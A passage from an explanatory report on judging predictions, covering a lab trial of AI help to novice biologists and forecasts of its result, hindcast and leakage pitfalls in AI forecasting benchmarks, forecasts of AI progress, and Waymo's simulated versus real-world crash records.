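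Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on cell culture. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques, so their data can't show whether AI affects experts differently. Anthropic has tested PhD-level biologists on written plans. It reported that they wrote better plans with its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, though no plan was fully viable. This test, too, leaves open how much the model would help in the laboratory. Righetti expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

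### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to guess them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for completing the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
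|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists forecast the completion rates least accurately, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work was at first, though with 17 of them the differences between groups are noisy. They did better on the ratio of completion with AI to completion without it (calculated here from the median forecasts). Their ratio is almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' pooled model later gave for the core sequence. The ratio for all respondents, 2.3, also lies inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore refuted most respondents' forecasts of how many novices would finish with AI, but left open whether they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

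The respondents changed their minds only a little. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right for one trial of models that would be three years old by 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this can't be attributed to the trial alone because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

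Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how a different result would change their risk estimates. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Few respondents expected that result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the models' advice has improved, those forecasts look low. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, which would test the forecasts.

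### How developers have used the evidence

Whether a null result should change a developer's safeguards depends on who bears the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift. Under that rule, an interval reaching 2.62 is no reason to remove them, especially once newer models have replaced the ones in the trial. A developer that required proof of uplift before acting would add no safeguards on the same evidence. Anthropic's rule makes more sense when the harm could be enormous and the safeguards have few drawbacks.

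In 2026 Anthropic moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was the first the company assessed under a February 2026 policy that puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. This approach suits evidence like the Active Site trial, which shifts an estimate without settling a yes-or-no question, but it also leaves outsiders with fewer definite commitments to hold the company to.

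Anthropic still used a threshold for the more serious question of novel weapons. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, it tested whether the model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy such a weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, points out that the decision depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The Active Site trial has little bearing on the decision, because a model's failure to help students finish an established procedure is almost no evidence about whether it could help specialists invent a new one.

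Laboratory trials are also slow. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. In a note for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and he considers skilled staff harder to find than money. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good ones take months to build. His proposal accepts some months of higher risk between trials because it assumes that developers can tighten the safeguards on a model after release. They can't do this reliably if anyone can download the model's weights, because they can't take back the copies.

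## Hindcasts and blind forecasts

The virologists and superforecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial made *blind forecasts*, meaning that they had to commit to their numbers before the results came out. A *hindcast* tests a prediction method on past cases whose outcomes are already known. Using the Active Site data to test a formula written now for converting benchmark scores into laboratory success rates would be a hindcast.

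Blind forecasts are better evidence than hindcasts, because nobody can adjust a prediction to fit an outcome that doesn't exist yet. They are best when the forecaster also publishes the scoring rule in advance, as OpenAI could do when it forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. A hindcast is the next best evidence if the method's makers didn't use its cases while building the method, and is worth little if they did. This ranking assumes similar numbers of cases. A careful hindcast on 1,000 cases is much better evidence than a single correct blind forecast, since a coin toss gets one yes-or-no forecast right half the time.

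### Old climate projections

Climate scientists run hindcasts by simulating the twentieth century and comparing the result with the temperature record. But they already knew that record when they built their models. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt, 2020) compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed, and found that ten were consistent with observations.

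A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modellers misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from 0.6 units of added forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.2°C from 0.4 units. The projection was 50% too high, but the ratio of warming to forcing is 0.5 in both cases, so the error came entirely from the forcing estimate. Similarly, James Hansen's main 1988 projection overestimated warming by about 50%, largely because he expected more methane and CFCs in the air. When judged by warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

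The adjustment could easily become an excuse. It is fair only if scientists can measure the inputs separately from the outcome, as they can with greenhouse gases. The claim must also be about the model rather than the forecast, because Hansen's projection was still wrong for anyone who used it to plan sea defences.

### Skill scores

Whether an error is large depends on how well a simple *baseline*, such as "no change", would have done. A skill score makes the comparison:

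skill = 1 − (method's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect method scores 1, a method no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For probability forecasts, the usual error measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose a company sells a system that predicts whether an AI product will have a serious incident in a given week. Over 1,000 weeks of use across many products, with 50 incidents, the system is right 94% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.05. Always predicting "no incident" would be right 95% of the time, and forecasting a 5% chance every week would give a Brier score of 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95). The system's skill relative to the 5% forecast is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.0475, or about −0.05, so its customers would do slightly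 better using that forecast instead.

Averaging scores over different kinds of question can also hide skill. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have a 5% chance and 50 about events that have a 50% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others has a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1 and looks better. But the first forecaster has a skill of 1 on the rare events, while the second has a skill of 0.4 on the others, so anyone worried about rare disasters should prefer the first.

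### Tuning and the choice of cases

If 1,000 people each invent a worthless rule for predicting ten yes-or-no outcomes, about one of them will get all ten right (1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰). That person has a perfect hindcast but still only a 50% chance of getting the next case right. A single team can produce a similarly misleading score in good faith, by trying many versions of a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how one company that sells AI forecasts tests changes on past questions but treats live tournaments as the real test, because a team can overfit any benchmark it keeps using.

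The choice of cases can be just as misleading. Some researchers generate questions from old news articles, and newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless someone had found one. Paleka and colleagues showed that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset containing that question. The bias can also keep reasonable questions out of a dataset. If a company closes in early 2025, hardly anyone will later write a question about its revenue that autumn, though it would have been a reasonable question to ask a forecaster in 2024.

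Even when a question is one that people really asked, its inclusion in a test can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 test of resolved questions can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" could not have resolved yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were trivial for similar reasons.

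For a hindcast to be trustworthy, its makers therefore need to fix the method, the baseline and the rule for choosing cases before they see any scores. The rule shouldn't depend on how the cases turned out, and it should admit only questions that could have resolved either way by the test date.

### Leakage in tests of language models

*Leakage* occurs when information about the outcome reaches the method being tested. The 2020 temperature record could not have influenced Hansen's 1988 model, but a language model may have learned the outcome of a past event in training, or may find a report of it if it can search the web.

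Testers commonly set the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked this method on about 390 resolved questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2017 page whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023, and a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023.

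The leaks greatly affect scores. On 93 questions, OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when given clean pages and 0.108 when given pages with strong leaks. Its skill relative to a constant 50% forecast rose from 0.03 to 0.57. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which a page had revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided that selection in *ForecastGym*. They saved the results of searches about open prediction-market questions, then repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the new results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of questions, depending on the search service. An AI judge classed the saved results the same way for 10% of questions, mostly by mistake or because the answer was already public. With one service, Google's Gemini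 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 on the saved results and 0.137 on the new, filtered results, which raises its skill from 0.10 to 0.45. On the saved results, none of the models they tested forecast as well as the market prices.

Even if evaluators remove every page containing later information, the order of search results can still leak it, because today's search engine ranks the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

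Leakage through training is harder to see. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but only as guidance for users. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It first responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of their November meeting. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed such a meeting. Testers could instead tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this method with nine models and 470 questions and found that it does not work.

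### Bench to the Future

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) describes FutureSearch's benchmark of past questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved when it wrote the question. AI agents can search only these pages, so they can't find the outcome, and testers can rerun the same test at any time.

Limiting a model's searches to the archive doesn't remove what it learned in training. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, used a second edition with 1,417 questions from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions were written. Such a hindcast becomes unusable as developers train models on more recent data. The archive's search tool also runs a live Google search and then drops pages that aren't in the archive.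 Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that today's ranking can therefore still give hints.

For its third edition, FutureSearch looked for signs that Claude Opus 5, trained on data up to May 2026, had learned the outcomes of questions from that April and May. If it had, its lead over other models should have been greatest on the questions that resolved earliest, and it should have made unusually many near-certain forecasts. Neither was true. It also got all five questions about hard-to-guess events in May wrong, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. Five questions is a small sample, since a model that could recall a quarter of such outcomes could still miss all five nearly a quarter of the time. Together the checks are fairly convincing, but they can't rule out that greater familiarity with the news of spring 2026 helped the model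 search better, even if it had learned no outcomes.

Wildman and colleagues say their results are comparable to forecasts on questions that were still open, and FutureSearch says hindcasts and live tests rank systems similarly. Both claims come from the benchmark's makers, so live contests run by others offer a more independent check. FutureSearch's system, which leads the company's own benchmark, ranked second of 284 bots in a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and 19th of 506 entries on another live test, ForecastBench. Good hindcast results evidently carry over to live questions to some extent, but this evidence covers only one system.

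Hindcasts are still more precise because they can include more questions. With 1,810 questions, FutureSearch could measure a difference of 0.01 between two systems' scores to within about 0.003. With 300 questions, a typical number for a tournament season, the margin would be about 0.007, which is too large to detect many real differences. A good approach is to use hindcasts to develop a system and live questions to judge it.

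### Replaying prediction markets

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. They gave nine freely downloadable models questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and let them read only posts and comments from before a set date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. The best result came from Qwen3-32B, whose score improved from 0.234 to 0.179.

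Access to the archive sometimes made forecasts worse. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved "no". Models tended to predict "no" without the archive, but when they had it, they found fans' excitement about the song and treated it as evidence for "yes".

The archive keeps out later posts, but Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to select the questions. An AI model searched the archive for evidence on each side, and they kept only questions where it found strong support for the answer that turned out to be correct. A forecaster can't know in advance which questions those are. The results therefore show what models can do when the evidence supports the correct answer, and probably overstate how much Reddit would help on an ordinary question.

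They also balanced the answers, so that about half of the final 216 questions resolved "no", compared with 83% of the full set of resolved questions. On the balanced set, always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so Qwen3-32B's 0.179 is a skill of 0.28. On the full set, always forecasting 17% would give 0.14, so a score of 0.179 would be a skill of −0.28. The model might well do better than 0.179 on the full set, but its score on the balanced set doesn't show whether it would.

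Wang and colleagues chose a different compromise, combining an archive with live web pages screened by an AI reviewer. The reviewer is shown neither the question nor the answer. Hiding the answer matters because the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), which is shown the answer, once withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations because it was correct. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested had a skill of about 0.31 relative to a constant forecast of 50%.

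These precautions are unnecessary when nobody knows the answer yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about the future. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI can match a crowd of human forecasters by looking up their forecasts, and that the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilled. But copying the crowd wouldn't put three AIs in the top five, and luck is a poor explanation for all three results.

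### Forecasts of AI progress

People also make blind forecasts about AI itself. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The last column gives their skill against a baseline of no change, calculated here from those figures:

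| | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
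| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 |

The respondents predicted benchmarks well and public opinion very badly. They expected concern about technology to rise about fivefold, when a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because some of the benchmark's problems were faulty. Epoch AI doubted this explanation at the time, but OpenAI's later audit implied that the highest legitimate score was about 84%.

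"No change" is an easy baseline to beat in a field that everyone expects to grow. Many respondents explained their revenue forecasts by saying that revenue was doubling or tripling every year. Tripling the starting figure gives $14.1 billion. Against that baseline, their skill falls from 0.44 to 0.12.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, though three questions are too few to show much.

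### Why forecasters were too cautious

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Prize problems.

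Todd blames his errors partly on caution. In early 2025 forecasters could see a slow long-run trend and a faster one since 2024, and he often forecast between them. The faster trend continued. This is a good explanation, but his examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Benchmark scores and revenue both rise when models improve faster than expected, so many of these misses may have the same cause. Forecasters who underestimated how fast models would improve would have been wrong on nearly every question.

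Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written in February 2026 by two of the scenario's co-authors, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The grade depends on the method of averaging. Counting each prediction separately in February gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, since it predicted that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026 and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

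Hausfather and colleagues' distinction between inputs and models is also useful here. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match humans by dividing the computing power this might need by the rate at which computing power was growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her premises held up well but her central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. If the growth rate was the mistake, someone could correct it and keep the method. But the twenty-year gap is between her forecast and newer forecasts. Nobody can score her forecast against the outcome yet, because AI that matches humans in everything has not arrived.

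Forecasters' overconfidence is sometimes visible before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *forecasting ai 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about AI in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them.

### The time-horizon trend since 2025

When METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025, it reported that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. People who looked only at the newer models got a doubling time closer to four months. Starting from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the two trends give these predictions:

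| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 35 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2 h 25 min | 4 h 45 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 h 50 min | 10 h 20 min | at least 16 h |

After 14 months, the longer trend's forecast was too low by a factor of at least four. The shorter trend's forecast was much closer, although METR's error bars for Claude Opus 4.5 were wide enough to include both. The last row also uses METR's enlarged set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable.

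Choosing the four-month trend now because it fits would be tuning to a known outcome. It was a successful blind forecast only for people who chose it in 2025. They had a reason to choose it, since recent models were better evidence about current methods than models from 2019, but the data didn't guarantee that the faster growth would last. The record supports extrapolating recent benchmark trends for about a year, with wide error bars that include both faster and slower growth. It gives much less support to forecasts of several years, where small differences in doubling time matter most. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 512.

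Even a correct extrapolation of METR's trend predicts only METR's measurement. Naam found that the horizon for real research at OpenAI, at 80% success, grew much more slowly than METR's. A forecast of what agents will do inside companies should therefore start from records of their work there. OpenAI's published records so far cover less than a year.

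## Driving simulators checked against road crashes

Self-driving cars have a much longer record of real use than AI research agents. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo has published simulations of how its cars handle dangerous situations, so outsiders can compare simulated safety claims with a large number of real outcomes.

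### Why test drives weren't enough

A car that has gone a long way without a fatal crash may be safe, or it may have been lucky. Suppose it has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in any given mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a tester can rule out that value of *p* at the usual 95% confidence level. The highest value that the tester can't rule out therefore satisfies

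(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

highest plausible p ≈ 3 / n

The same bound applies to any set of tests with no failures. A chatbot that passes all of 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of 0.3%.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile) to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, but the developer would then be testing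 the cars by releasing them.

The 275 million miles are a minimum that applies only if there are no deaths. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two deaths to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96, and at the human rate that would require 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's figure, but not without deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles, as Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper, but two crashes are compatible with anything from one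 fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

The calculation also treats every mile as a test of the same car, but Waymo often updates its software. Koopman suggests that companies reset the mile count after each major update, but then no version would ever drive enough miles for the calculation.

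### What Waymo simulates

Fatal crashes are rare, so testers use simulation to skip the uneventful miles. They can start each run a few seconds before a likely crash and repeat it with every new version of the software.

Some of Waymo's simulations start from its own test drives. When a safety driver takes over from the software, nobody can observe what the car would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company simulates it. Engineers give the same software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover, let it drive on in simulation, and check whether its path crosses anyone else's. If it does, they may also have to simulate how the other person would have reacted, which requires a model of human behaviour.

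Waymo also keeps a library of dangerous situations. For its service in San Francisco and Phoenix, the library held more than 13,000 scenarios, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Engineers reviewed the simulated collisions that followed safety drivers' takeovers and checked whether the library covered similar situations. This is a good check because the takeovers came from real traffic, but it can still miss situations too rare to have come up during test drives.

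*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor driving is enough on its own to justify a confident decision to release.

### Replaying fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulation that bears most directly on deaths. The researchers, from Waymo, took all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had replaced a driver.

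The researchers obtained usable records for 92 of the crashes but dropped one because the road had since changed too much. In the remaining 91, they considered replacing each of the first two parties to collide, but excluded pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers because Waymo's car could not stand in for them. They also left out places that Waymo hadn't mapped and roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. Of these drivers, 52 had made the unexpected move that led to the crash (initiators) and 39 had been reacting to someone else's (responders).

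An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that the client was Waymo or what the work was for. The researchers then timed the simulated car's approach so that it would meet the other party at the same spot if neither reacted. The software could react, but the other party never did, even where the real person had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this assumption conservative, which is usually true because most people try to avoid a crash. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

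When the software replaced the initiator, there were no collisions in any of 52 cases. When it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions (82%) and made four others less severe. The other three were unchanged, and in each one another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising, because many of the original drivers had run a red light, turned across oncoming traffic or drifted out of their lane. Working software that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane will avoid such crashes almost by definition. The simulation did little to test whether the software would work, since it reproduced the sensors' average performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that an automated car may cause kinds of crashes that human drivers don't.

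A bigger problem is that people crashed in every case studied, so the human drivers necessarily score zero. Suppose people crash in 100 of 10,000 dangerous situations, and some software also crashes in 100 of them, but its crashes are unrelated to the human ones. Replaying the human crashes would show the software avoiding about 99 of the 100, although it is no safer than the people. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how much safer Waymo is than a human driver, and Scanlon and colleagues warn against reading the study as a full estimate of safety impact.

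A follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, used a fairer comparison. It took the same set of crashes, leaving out those where the car was hit from behind, and replaced the responders with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the hazard. The model approaches each hazard the same way Waymo's software does, so any difference comes from how the two react. This removes the advantage the software had when it was compared only with people who had crashed, but the situations are still ones in which human drivers crashed. Neither study includes crashes that only software would have.

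### Waymo's record on the road

Real traffic includes the crashes that a library of human failures leaves out. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had over 271.3 million driverless miles, in five metropolitan areas, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer with an injured pedestrian. The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

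The 95% reduction is based on only about three such crashes for Waymo, compared with the 58 implied by the human rate. If we treat the human rate as exact and account only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large.

The human rate is harder to estimate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied Waymo's method to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The method starts with police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and then gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The resulting human rate varies greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Because the mileage data are annual averages, Waymo can't match the human rate to the times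 of day when its cars drive, although late-night driving is more dangerous.

Many people also don't report their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

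Critics also point out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so fewer people are in its cars to be injured. Koopman estimates that this alone would cut harm to occupants to a third of a normal taxi's. Waymo's best answer is that crashes in which airbags deployed fell just as much, and airbags deploy in empty cars too. Koopman also notes, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, that the average car on the road is about 12 years old and much less safe than a new one. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, which it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, that suggests the age of the cars matters little, since injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

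Other objections limit the claim without refuting it. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. If they help often, the record is good evidence about Waymo's service but weaker evidence about its software.

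The most useful outside check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers started with crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

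The IIHS results varied more across cities. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting by district probably raises its estimate of the human rate there, but the wide gap is still a reason to treat results for single cities with caution.

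IIHS's study is only partly independent of Waymo. Its researchers decided which crashes to count, but they relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Nobody can check the other robotaxi companies this way, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that regulators collect crash reports to monitor incidents, and that incident counts can't be used to rank companies without a measure of exposure, such as mileage. California's reports of how often safety drivers took over can't be used to rank companies either, because a company that tests on harder roads will report more takeovers.

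### Comparing the simulation with the road

Scanlon and colleagues' results can be set beside the road data, because both concern what happens when Waymo's software replaces one driver. The simulated column below combines initiators and responders, as calculated here from the paper's case counts:

| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Fewer injury crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% |
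| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% |

The simulation correctly predicted that Waymo's software would do least to prevent front-to-rear crashes, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes on the road. Applying the simulated percentages to the number of crashes of each type that human drivers would have had gives an overall reduction of 84%, compared with a real reduction of 85% for these five types.

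Much of that agreement is luck. The front-to-rear figure comes from five cases, and its uncertainty alone would allow an overall reduction anywhere from about 77% to 93%. The simulation used fatal crashes in one city and software from February 2021, whereas the road data cover injuries of every severity in five areas and many later versions. The road figures were also already public when the calculation was done, so it was not a blind forecast. Still, the pattern across crash types supports the claim that Waymo's software prevents most of the crashes that human drivers cause at intersections and by leaving their lane, because that pattern could easily have come out differently.

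Unlike the reconstructions, the road data include any crashes that Waymo's software caused in ways a human driver wouldn't. Since Waymo's crash totals are so low, such crashes can't have been common enough to cancel the benefit.

Failures that would not appear in a replay of human crashes can still be serious. In October 2023 another driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it drove to the kerb. In December 2025 Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of San Francisco junctions when a power cut turned off the traffic lights. Waymo also issued a recall that month because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. These last two failures hardly affect an injury rate.

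The road data still can't be used to test several simulated claims. Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to test the finding about responders in such crashes. Surface-street data also can't support claims about freeways, snow, or a software version that Waymo released last week.

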